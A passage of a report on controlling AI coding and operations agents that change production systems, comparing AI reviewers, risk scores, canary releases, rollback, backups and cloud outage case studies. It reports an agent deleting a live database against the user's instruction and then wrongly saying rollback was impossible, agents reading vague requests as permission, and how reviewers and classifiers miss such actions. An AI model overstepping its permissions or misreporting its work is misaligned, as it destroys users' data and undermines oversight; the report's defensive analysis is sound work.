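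*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained risk score with a language model on 2,980 changes at Amazon Prime Video, 5% of which had caused incidents. The changes were to application code, not infrastructure. With six worked examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 78% of the harmful changes, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were harmful. The risk score, trained on measurements such as code complexity, caught 79%, and 93% of its flags were correct. The researchers used a language model to take many of those measurements.

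The trained score may do worse on future changes than it did in its tests. Those tests used cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one set of changes into training and testing sets, usually ignoring their dates, so the score may have been trained on newer changes than the ones it was tested on. On a public collection of open-source changes, 69% of its flags were correct. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

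The table applies some of these measured rates to the earlier example of 10,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, with five minutes to check each flag. The last row uses the best screen from the study by Hossain and colleagues, where a person judged every request, taking about 33 seconds on each.

| Control | Harmful changes caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
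| Reviewer in the example | 45 | 100 | 31% | 12 hours |
| Auto mode | 41 | 40 | 51% | 7 hours |
| Meta's 2024 score, flagging 10% | 21 | 979 | 2% | 83 hours |
| SENTRY | 31 | 1,066 | 3% | 91 hours |
| People judging every change | 38 | 1,413 | 3% | 92 hours |

The rates in the table can't be compared across controls, because each set comes from a different kind of work. Auto mode checked a coding agent's actions, Meta's score covered application code, SENTRY covered bank changes, and the volunteers reviewed office tasks. Predicting an incident from a description of a change is also harder than recognising a command that nobody asked for. A fair comparison, which none of these studies made, would give the same infrastructure changes to an AI reviewer, a risk score and engineers who know the systems, and record what each missed.

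### When the agent and its reviewer share a mistake

An AI reviewer offers less protection than one would expect from its catch rate if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, an agent may assume that shrinking a database's storage keeps the data, because that is true of many systems described in its training text. A reviewer trained on similar text may make the same assumption and approve the change.

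A reviewer that misses 10% of harmful changes, whatever their cause, lets 10 out of 100 through. If 30 of the 100 come from a false assumption that the reviewer shares with the agent, and it misses all 30 and 10% of the other 70, it lets 37 through. A test on harmful changes from other sources could still show a 90% catch rate.

Auto mode's misses may reflect errors that the agent and the classifier share. Both are Claude models, and in many of the misses both treated a vague request as permission. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't correct assumptions the two already share. The misses don't prove that the errors are shared, however, because a model from another company might have misread the same requests.

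Using a different company's model as the reviewer may help, although it was probably trained on much of the same public text. Giving the reviewer independent evidence is more reliable. Terraform's plan lists the deletion of the customer database regardless of what either model assumes, and a written rule can block the deletion without relying on either model. People can share an agent's mistakes too, as when an Amazon engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki.

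### When a steady score hides a new failure

A risk score is trained on past incidents, so it may rate a new kind of harmful change as low risk. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a month and its score flags the changes behind 12 of them. Agents then begin to cause five more incidents a month through a kind of change that the score misses. The score still flags 12 harmful changes a month and about as many harmless ones as before, so a chart of its flags looks normal. Its catch rate has fallen from 60% to 48%, but the company will notice only if it traces the new incidents back to the changes that caused them.

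Meta's percentile thresholds can also hide a general rise in risk. A rule that flags the riskiest 10% will flag 1,000 of every 10,000 changes even if the number of harmful ones doubles. The older statistical model counted how many diffs an author had already released, so an agent that had released thousands could look like an experienced engineer.

Abreu and colleagues warn that their model may become less accurate over time and need retraining. Its training data ended in May 2023, before coding agents were common. SENTRY also needs retraining as the bank's systems change, and Arulpragasam and colleagues have not yet automated that retraining.

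Having people inspect a small random sample of unflagged changes is unlikely to catch the harmful ones the AI reviewer missed. In the example of 10,000 changes, the reviewer leaves about 9,855 unflagged, five of them harmful. A sample of 200 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those five.

Some failures, like the `customers_small` workaround, also show up only across several actions. In July 2026 OpenAI moved towards monitoring sequences of an agent's actions instead of judging each one separately. Auto mode's classifier also receives the agent's earlier tool calls, so it could in principle connect such steps. But when Anthropic tried also giving it the agent's messages and the results of the tool calls, it did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read.

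## Gradual release, automatic stopping and undoing

A canary release applies a change to a small part of the system and measures the effects, whereas an AI reviewer or a risk score has to predict whether the change will do harm. A canary release can therefore catch faults that nobody foresaw, but some users experience those faults. The method also depends on being able to undo the change, which is usually easy for a new version of a web server and may be impossible for a deletion.

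### A canary release, step by step

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a minute, and an agent makes a server change that causes 2% of requests to fail. The pipeline first applies the change to servers that handle 1% of the traffic. For five minutes, it compares failures on those servers with failures on the unchanged ones. Both measurements have to cover the same five minutes because failures also rise for other reasons, such as a busy evening.

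The changed servers handle 500 requests in that time and 10 fail, so the pipeline rolls the servers back. If it had changed every server at once and taken as long to detect the failures, about 1,000 requests would have failed. If the first group had looked healthy, the pipeline would have widened the release, perhaps to 10% of the traffic and then to half, waiting again at each step.

Someone has to decide how many failed requests should stop a release. If 0.1% of requests fail even when the release is harmless, 500 requests will produce half a failure on average. A pipeline that stops a release at two failures will then stop about 9% of harmless releases by chance, or 54 a day at a company that makes 600 a day. If it stops at five instead, it will wrongly stop about one release every ten days and still catch the 2% fault within five minutes about 98% of the time. These figures assume that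 failures are independent, which they often are not.

Amazon releases its own software this way. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) announced an article on "hands-off" deployment by Clare Liguori, one of its principal engineers. IPS News' *At Amazon, it’s a ‘hands-off’ approach to continuous integration and continuous deployment* quotes her explaining that Amazon groups its releases into "waves" of increasing size to balance risk and speed. Amazon waits between steps, for a period called "bake time", so that faults can appear. Graphite, a company that sells code review tools, quotes Liguori as saying in 2021 that when a release causes an alarm, the pipeline has usually started rolling it back before the on-call engineer has logged in.

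Amazon also limits how much a single step can change. Each of its cloud regions has several Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres, and AWS says one of its most important rules is to avoid changing more than one zone in a region at a time. In the same guidance, AWS recommends feature flags, settings that turn part of a program on or off, so that engineers can switch off a new feature that causes problems without rolling back the whole release.

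### Faults that a short wait misses

A fault that breaks one request in 10,000 would probably get through the canary above, because there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 requests would trigger it. After full release it would break one request a minute, or 1,440 a day. Waiting five hours at 1% of traffic would give a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once, but the three failures expected from it would not stand out among about 30 ordinary ones. Counting each type of error separately helps, because three errors of a new type are much easier to notice.

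Some faults take time to appear. A program with a memory leak uses a little more memory every hour, so it may run well all day and crash at night. Other faults depend on an event, such as the monthly payroll run. A company could wait longer between steps, but waiting 32 hours at each of three steps would take four days. A company whose agents produce 600 changes a day will be tempted to release them in quick succession without bake time (a wait to see whether faults appear), which AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists as a common mistake.

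The pipeline may also measure the wrong thing, or nothing at all. A shop's server can report success while showing every customer an empty list of orders. A change that opens a database to the whole internet breaks no requests, so it will pass a canary test that counts failures. A written rule about network access is a better control for that change. AWS warns users of its machine-learning service that automatic rollback does not work during a release if they have set up no alarms.

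When there are many changes, waiting can also make it unclear which one to stop if failures rise. If each of 600 daily changes waits an hour, an average of 25 are waiting at any moment.

### Gandalf

Microsoft had this difficulty on its Azure cloud, which had more than 300 releases a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to find and stop the release that caused a fault.

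Gandalf groups error messages into types and uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly. To find the cause, Gandalf treats each fault on a machine as a vote against every release that reached the machine before the fault, and as evidence in favour of any release that arrived afterwards. For one period of time, a release's score is

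log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

where P is the number of faults that followed the release and B is the number that came before it. If 40 machines developed a fault after an update and 2 had it earlier, the score is log 13, or about 2.6. If 38 had it earlier, the score is about −2.6, and the cause is probably something else, such as failing hardware.

Gandalf combines the scores for several periods and gives the most weight to the first hour. It rules out a release unless nearly all the machines with the fault had received it, then picks the release with the highest score among the rest as the cause. A classifier trained on past cases then decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to justify stopping the release. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each release and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. In one case that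 needed the slower analysis, the fault appeared more than 32 hours after the release.

Gandalf assessed over 1,200 regional releases of the services through which customers create and manage their machines. It raised 39 alerts, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real faults. Its precision, the share of alerts that were right, was 94.9%. Li and colleagues give its recall as 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of harmful releases caught, and Gandalf caught 37 of 39, or about 95%. The published figure is close to the share of all releases that Gandalf did not wrongly approve.

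Gandalf stopped 155 critical failures in the software that runs underneath customers' machines, with a precision of 92.4%. Its reported recall of 100% means that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through. Nearly all the authors worked for Microsoft, and no outsider checked the counts.

Even so, these alerts were far more reliable than the predictions made before a change. About 3% of the Azure releases were harmful, a rate similar to ING's, but 95% of Gandalf's alerts were right, compared with about 4% of the flags at ING. The two systems judged different kinds of work, but most of the gap is probably because Gandalf could detect damage that ING's models had to predict from a description. The damage was usually small, since Gandalf stopped over 99% of the suspicious releases to customers' machines before they reached full production.

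Gandalf once stopped an update to the service that manages computing resources. The team behind the update said, based on past experience, that the faults were unrelated, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. The team then investigated and found that the update was at fault. A company that lets people override an automatic stop should probably require new evidence from them.

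Gandalf also made mistakes that would matter for changes made by agents. One faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer's own update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf wrongly flagged the customer's update as the cause. If an agent deleted something that wasn't needed until a week later, the failure would be just as hard to trace. One of Gandalf's two misses came from incomplete logs, and the other from a component that reported every problem as a general timeout.

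### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores an old program or setting, but it may leave other effects of the change in place. If an agent publishes a password and somebody uses it to copy a customer list, the company can replace the password but cannot get the list back. If an agent wrongly emails 40,000 customers to say that their accounts are closed, the company can only send a correction. A canary would have helped with the emails, because the first 1% would have gone to only 400 people, but it would not have helped with the password, because a single exposure is enough for somebody to use it.

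The storage edit in the running example suits a canary release as poorly as the password does. The customer database is a single resource, so the first step of the release deletes all of it. Monitoring would raise an alarm within seconds as customers failed to log in, and the pipeline would promptly set the storage back to 500 gigabytes, but this would not recover the data.

However, a canary would catch the `customers_small` workaround, in which the agent changes the application's settings to use a new, empty database. If the pipeline applies the new settings to 1% of the shop's traffic, those customers cannot log in, and the pipeline switches them back to the old database. This works because the old database still holds every record, whereas the storage edit leaves nothing to go back to.

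A company can also test a dangerous change on a copy of its system. Amazon (2026) has added release management to AWS DevOps Agent, its AI assistant for running systems. The agent reviews new code for changes that could affect the rest of an application, such as renaming a parameter that another program still uses. It then writes tests for that change and runs them in an environment the customer provides. These checks happen before the change reaches production, so they complement a canary release rather than replace it. Amazon's announcement gives no figures for what the agent catches or how often it raises false alarms.

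Such a test could easily miss the storage edit, because a test database often starts out empty, and its replacement would also be empty and work normally. To catch the edit, the test has to add records before the change and check for them afterwards.

### Keeping a way back

Delayed deletion is the simplest protection for the customer database. When the provider receives a deletion request, it disconnects the database but keeps the data for a fixed time, such as 48 hours. If the deletion was a mistake, the shop stops working at once, someone notices, and the company reconnects the database with every record intact. Agents can still delete old databases without waiting for approval, and the company pays for two more days of storage.

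The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. If the finance team opens an archive only once a year, nobody might notice it is missing until long after the 48 hours have passed. The agent must also be unable to skip the delay or empty the storage that holds deleted data.

Backups cover losses that people notice later, but they are always somewhat out of date. If a shop takes 20 orders a minute, makes a backup at 2 a.m. and loses its database at 2 p.m., the restored database will be missing 14,400 orders. A backup may also be incomplete or unreadable, and the only way to find out is to restore it. A company can run this test automatically every week by loading the latest backup into a spare database, counting the records and checking that the newest order is recent.

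Relying on the agent to make the backup is risky. In the virtual-machine experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agents that worked without Terraform had to save a copy of the machine before deleting it, and they failed to save the copy. Those agents ran on GPT-4-era models, and current ones would probably do better, but a scheduled backup doesn't depend on the agent.

The backups need their own credentials, in an account that the agent cannot reach. The program that writes them should be able to add new copies but not delete old ones. Otherwise one mistaken command or stolen key can remove both the database and its backups. Automatic snapshots are little use against a deletion if they disappear along with their database, as Grigorev's did.

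### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He said the company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

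Separating the development and live databases would have helped most here. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation and did not restrict the agent's access to the live data. If the agent had only had access to a development copy, it could have disobeyed him and still done little damage. He recovered the data through a rollback only because he did not take the agent's word that one was unavailable. Anyone in his position would do well to ask the provider, or try the recovery on a spare copy, before giving up.

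At PocketOS, a narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Even without one, the 48-hour delay on Railway's web dashboard would have limited the damage if it had also covered the API. At the time, users had less protection from an agent's mistakes through the API than from their own on the dashboard, even though an agent acts faster and is less likely to hesitate.

The incident is also a reason to keep a backup elsewhere. Even if the existing backups only looked unavailable, as Railway maintains, a copy under separate credentials would have let Crane start restoring data without waiting for his host. A canary would not have helped either company. Approval prompts might have helped, but only if they covered the deletion and the person reading them understood what it would remove.

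### Agents that undo failed repairs

Companies also use agents to repair systems that have already failed, and a bad repair can make an outage worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents in which one detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if measurements show that it made things worse. Only the last two can change the system, and they cannot do so at the same time.

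STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a single number:

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite. STRATUS records the severity, runs up to 20 commands and measures again. If the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the repair. Otherwise it reverses the commands, starting with the last.

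Chen and colleagues define a safety condition, transactional no-regression, under which the severity between repairs never rises above its level when the failure was first detected. They prove it one repair at a time. A repair that STRATUS keeps has not raised the severity, and one that it reverses leaves the system exactly as it was, so no sequence of repairs can end above the starting level. The severity may still rise during a repair. In one of their examples, it goes from 15 to 24 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and users experience the higher severity until then.

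The proof assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, which is not true of a deleted database or a sent email. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

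The guarantee also depends on how well the severity number measures actual harm. With equal weights, a repair that clears three minor alerts and shuts down one server lowers the severity by two, so STRATUS keeps it, even if that server handles invoicing.

STRATUS, running on GPT-4o, repaired 9 of 13 simulated cloud failures from the AIOpsLab benchmark, while the best competing agent repaired 6. STRATUS repaired only 2 when it had one attempt at each failure, and 3 when it could retry but couldn't undo its failed attempts. So retrying helped very little without undoing. With both, STRATUS took about 13.5 minutes per failure, nearly four times as long as the best competitor.

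On a second collection, ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 failures. In eight cases, it found that restarting the affected programs made the simulated fault disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that this might not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that remains after a restart. A score based on alerts would still count the restart as a repair.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, built a harder test of 90 failures in *SREGym*. Thirteen of the failures were of types missing from the older tests, such as disk errors and overloads that continue after their cause has gone. The researchers ran STRATUS and Claude Code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without "noise", meaning brief, unrelated faults of the kind that production systems always have.

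| Failures repaired | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 90, without noise | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 13 of new types, without noise | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| 13 of new types, with noise | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit the undo mechanism for STRATUS's narrow lead in the first row. But Claude Code, a general coding agent without that mechanism, did much better than STRATUS in the other three rows. The agents differ in many ways besides undoing, and the researchers did not test STRATUS with its undo switched off, so the effect of undoing on a newer model is unclear. The success rates also don't measure how much damage the failed repairs did, and limiting that damage is the main reason for wanting an undo.

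The agents often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. In the runs without noise, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the failures it misdiagnosed, after an average of nearly four attempts. Agents also tended to pursue the first plausible fault they found, which was sometimes the noise. This kind of trial and error is acceptable when every attempt is reversible, as with restarting a server or changing a setting.

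Evidence from real companies is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. A company that wants to try a repair agent in production could start by letting the agent run only commands that the company has already tested undoing on a copy of the production system.

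## When the automatic controls themselves fail

A policy engine that can stop every change is itself a production system, and its failure can affect more people and systems than most of the changes it checks. A bad edit to one web server affects the people using that server, while a bad edit to the engine can halt all 600 of a company's daily changes or let them all through unchecked.

Google, AWS and Cloudflare had major outages in 2025 that started in automatic systems meant to keep their services safe or available. The companies trace the outages to ordinary bugs, not to AI agents. But agents' changes depend on the same kinds of systems, and agents use them more heavily than people do.

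### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google uses a program called Service Control to check requests to its cloud against policies such as quotas, which limit how much each customer may use. On 12 June 2025 the program crashed in every region. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025), from the status page of a Google Cloud customer, reprints Google's full report.

Google had introduced the fault two weeks earlier, when it added code for extra quota checks. It released the code region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies quota data around the world within seconds, so every region read the blank fields almost at once. The new code could not handle them, so it crashed, restarted, read the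 same policy and crashed again.

The new check had no feature flag, which would have let Google switch it on for its own projects first. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. The check did have a "red button" for turning it off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the check off everywhere within 40 minutes. In some large regions, however, all the restarting copies of Service Control read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

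The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour. Google then froze changes to Service Control and manual updates to its policies. It promised to roll out policy data gradually and to let requests through if a check malfunctions.

A company that writes rules for agents could repeat this mistake on a small scale. It might test a new deletion rule on one team for a week and find no fault because nobody on that team deleted a database.

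### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

The AWS outage began when two copies of a repair program got in each other's way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, disappeared from the internet's address book, DNS. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new list of the addresses where customers can reach DynamoDB. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the lists into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails. The fault needed an unlucky sequence:

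1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer list.
3. The first Enactor resumed and put its old list over the new one, without repeating the check.
4. The second Enactor, clearing away outdated lists, deleted the one that the first had just applied.

This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m., and engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

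Other automatic systems prolonged the outage. The one that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and its attempts to reconnect timed out before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the system had reconnected to all the servers by 5:28 a.m. Health checks then began taking working equipment out of service because they tested new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. Engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m., which restored the capacity. The whole event lasted 14 and a half hours.

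AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the bug. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

Two agents could collide in the same way. Each might pass a policy check, and then one could delete a database that the other has just put into service. A similar gap exists when OPA approves a plan at noon and the pipeline applies it at 12:30, because the infrastructure may change in between. Repeating the check at the moment of each change would close most of this gap.

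### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. It uses a file of traits that a program regenerates every five minutes and sends to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reported that this file brought down much of its service for about three hours.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed permissions on the database behind the file to control access more precisely. The change was correct, but it made more tables visible to the program that builds the file, and the program began listing duplicate traits. The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software reading it allowed up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

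The fault was harder to diagnose because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually. For a while, each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic file updates, then manually queued an earlier file. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

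Cloudflare already released software in stages and could reverse it automatically. It had not applied the same method to configuration data, according to *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing such outages. A simple comparison with the previous version would have caught the faulty file.

### Failing open, failing closed

When a policy engine stops working, a company can either let changes through unchecked (failing open) or hold them all (failing closed). An engine available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 25 changes an hour, about 18 changes would arrive during that time.

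If 50 in 10,000 changes are harmful, as in the earlier example, failing open would let about one harmful change a year reach production unchecked. Failing closed would delay 18 changes a month, none by more than 43 minutes, which most companies should accept to avoid that risk. But 99.9% availability also allows for a single outage of nearly nine hours a year, which would delay about 220 changes and perhaps the repair of the controls themselves.

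Agents make failing open riskier than the average suggests, because an agent may retry a change that the engine has already refused. If the engine refuses a deletion at 2 p.m. and the agent tries again at 2:05, during an outage, the deletion goes through.

Whether a control fails open or closed should depend on the kind of action. Deletions and permission changes should fail closed, because a mistake may be permanent. Restarting a web server can usually fail open. Google's choice to fail open is reasonable for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour, but it would be reckless for a rule that protects customer records.

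A third option is to keep using the last rules that worked. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it now does this where possible and calls it "fail stale". If the old configuration is missing too, Cloudflare chooses for each product whether to fail open or fail closed. Old rules help when a new rule is broken, but if the engine itself is down, something else has to apply them, such as a spare copy of the engine in each pipeline.

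None of these settings helps if the control responds but gives wrong answers. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond. In October the system responded with invalid data, so the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. On Cloudflare's older software, the bad file didn't crash the software but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people. A company can check for this kind of fault by sending its engine two test plans every minute, one that it must refuse and one that it must allow.

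The engine can also face a surge of retries when it restarts after an outage. If 18 agents are waiting and each retries once a second, an engine that normally receives one request every two and a half minutes will receive 18 a second. Agents should wait longer after each failure, by a partly random amount, so that they do not all retry at once.

### When a control blocks its own repair

Suppose a company runs its policy engine inside the Kubernetes cluster it protects, and configures the engine to fail closed, blocking changes when it is down. If every copy of the engine crashes, Kubernetes can't start new ones, because the engine would have to approve them. The company can avoid this by exempting the engine's own programs from the check, but it then needs another way to protect them.

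Facebook had a much larger version of this problem on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity instead cut all the links between its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained that an audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Its DNS servers were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach a data centre. This rule is sensible when one server has a bad connection, but this time it made all the servers withdraw at once.

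Engineers lost remote access and many of their repair tools. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further. Facebook still considered that security worth the slower recovery. It credited its success in restoring everything without a second failure to regular drills in which it takes a service or region offline.

### Who may change the rules

Rules depend on data such as database labels, lists of exceptions and the inventory of systems, so agents should be kept from editing that data as well as the rules themselves. Agents could still propose edits, but someone outside the team that wants the edit should approve it.

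Microsoft had an outage in February 2026 because an automated job applied a sound security rule to the wrong storage accounts. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the recurring job turned off anonymous access to storage accounts, a common security requirement. A data fault led it to include some of Microsoft's own accounts that need anonymous access because they hold software that customers' virtual machines download. As a result, customers in several regions could no longer create or expand virtual machines.

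Microsoft had introduced the job region by region, but the bad data quickly affected all regions. Microsoft's preliminary review put the start of the trouble at 19:46 UTC, while a copy of the final review, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), puts it at 18:03. Engineers disabled the job at 21:18, but this did not restore access to the accounts, so they had to restore it region by region. The returning traffic then overloaded an identity service, and full recovery took until 06:05 the next morning.

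A company should therefore release rules and their data in stages, perhaps to one team, then a tenth of the pipelines, then all of them. Someone will notice if a new rule is too strict, because refusals jump, but a staged release will probably miss a rule that is too lax, because nothing visible happens. To catch lax rules, the company can run its set of invented plans at each stage and confirm that the engine still refuses the dangerous ones.

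Staging delays urgent rules. If it takes an hour, about 25 changes pass under the old rule. Cloudflare used to send out configuration instantly, partly to respond to attackers, but concluded after its outages that such speed is "rarely necessary".

Even an off switch can cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers turned off an internal testing tool that did not support the protection they were rolling out against a newly discovered vulnerability. They followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule quickly, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the procedure on that type of rule before, and it triggered an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) described the company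 as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Such switches can work, as Google's red button did in June, but they need to be tested on every type of rule before an emergency.

### Emergency access

Engineers need a way to bypass automatic controls that have failed. Many companies call this "break glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. At Cloudflare, it lets certain people raise their own permissions for urgent repairs. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Only a handful of people could use the emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised the emergency procedures in April 2026.

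An emergency route can fail too if it relies on the usual login and approval systems. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets companies grant powerful roles for a limited time, often after a colleague approves. On 22 December 2025, it had faults for more than ten hours, and some customers could not reliably activate or approve these roles. A company that depends on such a service should keep at least one emergency account that works without it.

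Emergency access is more tempting to abuse when it is easy to use. An engineer with a deadline may call an ordinary change urgent because a rule keeps blocking it, or leave the extra permissions on afterwards. A thief who finds the credential gets past every control at once, and so could an agent that finds it, as at PocketOS.

Requiring approval first would prevent some of this abuse but might block a real repair at 3 a.m. It is usually better to grant emergency access immediately, alert several colleagues, revoke the access after an hour or so, and have someone else review every action the next day. Agents should never hold the emergency credential. If staff use it every week, they are probably abusing it or the normal rules are too strict.

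A company cannot use its own emergency access to override a control that belongs to its provider. In May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. InfoQ (2026) reported that Railway blamed an automated action that had flagged its account by mistake, and that Google had given no public explanation. Khanduri and De Arkland, writing for Railway, said that staff filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager directly. Google restored access to the account seven minutes after the ticket, but the servers were still stopped and the disks unreachable. A small customer without an account manager might have waited much longer for a person to review the suspension.

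### Would a human reviewer have prevented these outages?

In most of these failures, a reviewer would have had little chance of seeing the fault, so they are a weak argument for keeping people in charge of each change.

Google's failure is the most likely exception. A careful reader of the new code might have noticed that it did not handle blank fields. Someone reading the policy two weeks later might have seen the blanks, but would also have needed to know that they could crash every region. Google's first summary, relayed by thenote.app's *RESOLVED* (2025), blamed an invalid automated update, but the full report leaves it unclear whether a person made the policy change.

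At AWS, each list of addresses was valid when the Planner wrote it, and the fault came from the timing. At Cloudflare, the program produced 288 files a day, too many for anyone to read. A reviewer would have seen a problem with the permission change only if they remembered how another team's program used the database. At Facebook, a second engineer might have questioned the command, but the company did not publish the command's text.

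People did review the code behind another Cloudflare outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a job meant to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had done by hand. The job looked up the addresses awaiting deletion but left out a value, so it received every customer's addresses and began to delete them all. The code had passed testing and review because both concentrated on what happens when a customer requests a removal, and neither covered a job that acts on its own.

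This case gives some support to the older method, because a person handling one request at a time could have made the same mistake but would have harmed far fewer customers before someone complained. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. A limit of 20 an hour would have held the number to about 17. Cloudflare plans a similar protection that will stop changes that are too fast or too broad. An agent that deletes old databases should also have a rate limit, whatever its permissions.

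Published outage reports cannot show whether automation or people cause more harm, because companies seldom disclose how many bad changes their automatic systems prevented. The reports are better evidence about recovery. People found the causes, switched off the faulty automation and restored service, sometimes without a written procedure. They could do this only because they understood the systems and eventually got access to them.

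A company that stops reviewing most changes will still need such people, and they will have fewer chances to learn how its systems work. Regular drills can make up for some of that. Even if Cloudflare's had taken each of 200 participants half a day, the total would be 800 hours. The company with 600 changes a day would spend about that much time on eight days of ten-minute reviews.

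## Replacing a human approval step

A company can replace human approval for one kind of change at a time, keeping reviewers on everything else until it has evidence that they aren't needed. It starts by examining the reviewers' past decisions, which are the best record of what the approval step has been stopping.

### Collecting past rejections

Suppose reviewers at the company with 600 changes a day reject 2% of them. They would make 100 rejections in about 5,000 changes, or a little over eight days. A smaller company would take longer. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes how Rewind, which sells data backups, let an AI reviewer approve some of its code changes. Rewind was merging about forty pull requests a day, so at the same rejection rate it would need about 125 working days to reach 100 rejections.

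Each rejection also needs a reason. A hypothetical set of 100 rejections might include 30 plans that would have destroyed data, 25 that gave too much access, 20 that wasted money, 15 that came at a bad time and 10 that only one engineer could have recognised as wrong. A rule can reject most of the plans that would destroy data, but it can't reject the last 10 until that engineer explains what was wrong with them.

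Reviewers often don't write down the reasons for their decisions. Voss, who writes about software on a personal site, cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Rejections usually do come with a comment, but it may be only "not this week". Before it writes any rules, a company may have to spend a month or two asking reviewers for a one-line reason for each decision.

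The record also omits harmful changes that reviewers approved. If reviewers missed a quarter of all harmful changes, about 33 would be missing from the record for every 100 they correctly rejected. Some of these can be found in past incidents and reverts.

### Sorting changes by what they could destroy

The next step is to sort changes by whether the company can undo them and by their blast radius. The length of an edit is a poor guide to either. North describes a twelve-line change that adds an index to a fifty-million-row table, which can lock the table and take production down. A 3,000-line change that regenerates routine code may carry almost no risk.

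| Class of change | Example | Control | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Searching a server's logs | A credential that cannot change anything | Decides what the agent may read |
| Easy to undo, few users affected | Restarting one web server | Written rule and an hourly limit | Reads a weekly sample |
| Easy to undo, many users affected | New settings for every web server | Written rule, canary release, automatic rollback | Investigates releases that the pipeline stops |
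| Deletion with a way back | Removing an old test database | Label check, 48-hour delay, separate backup | Can cancel during the delay |
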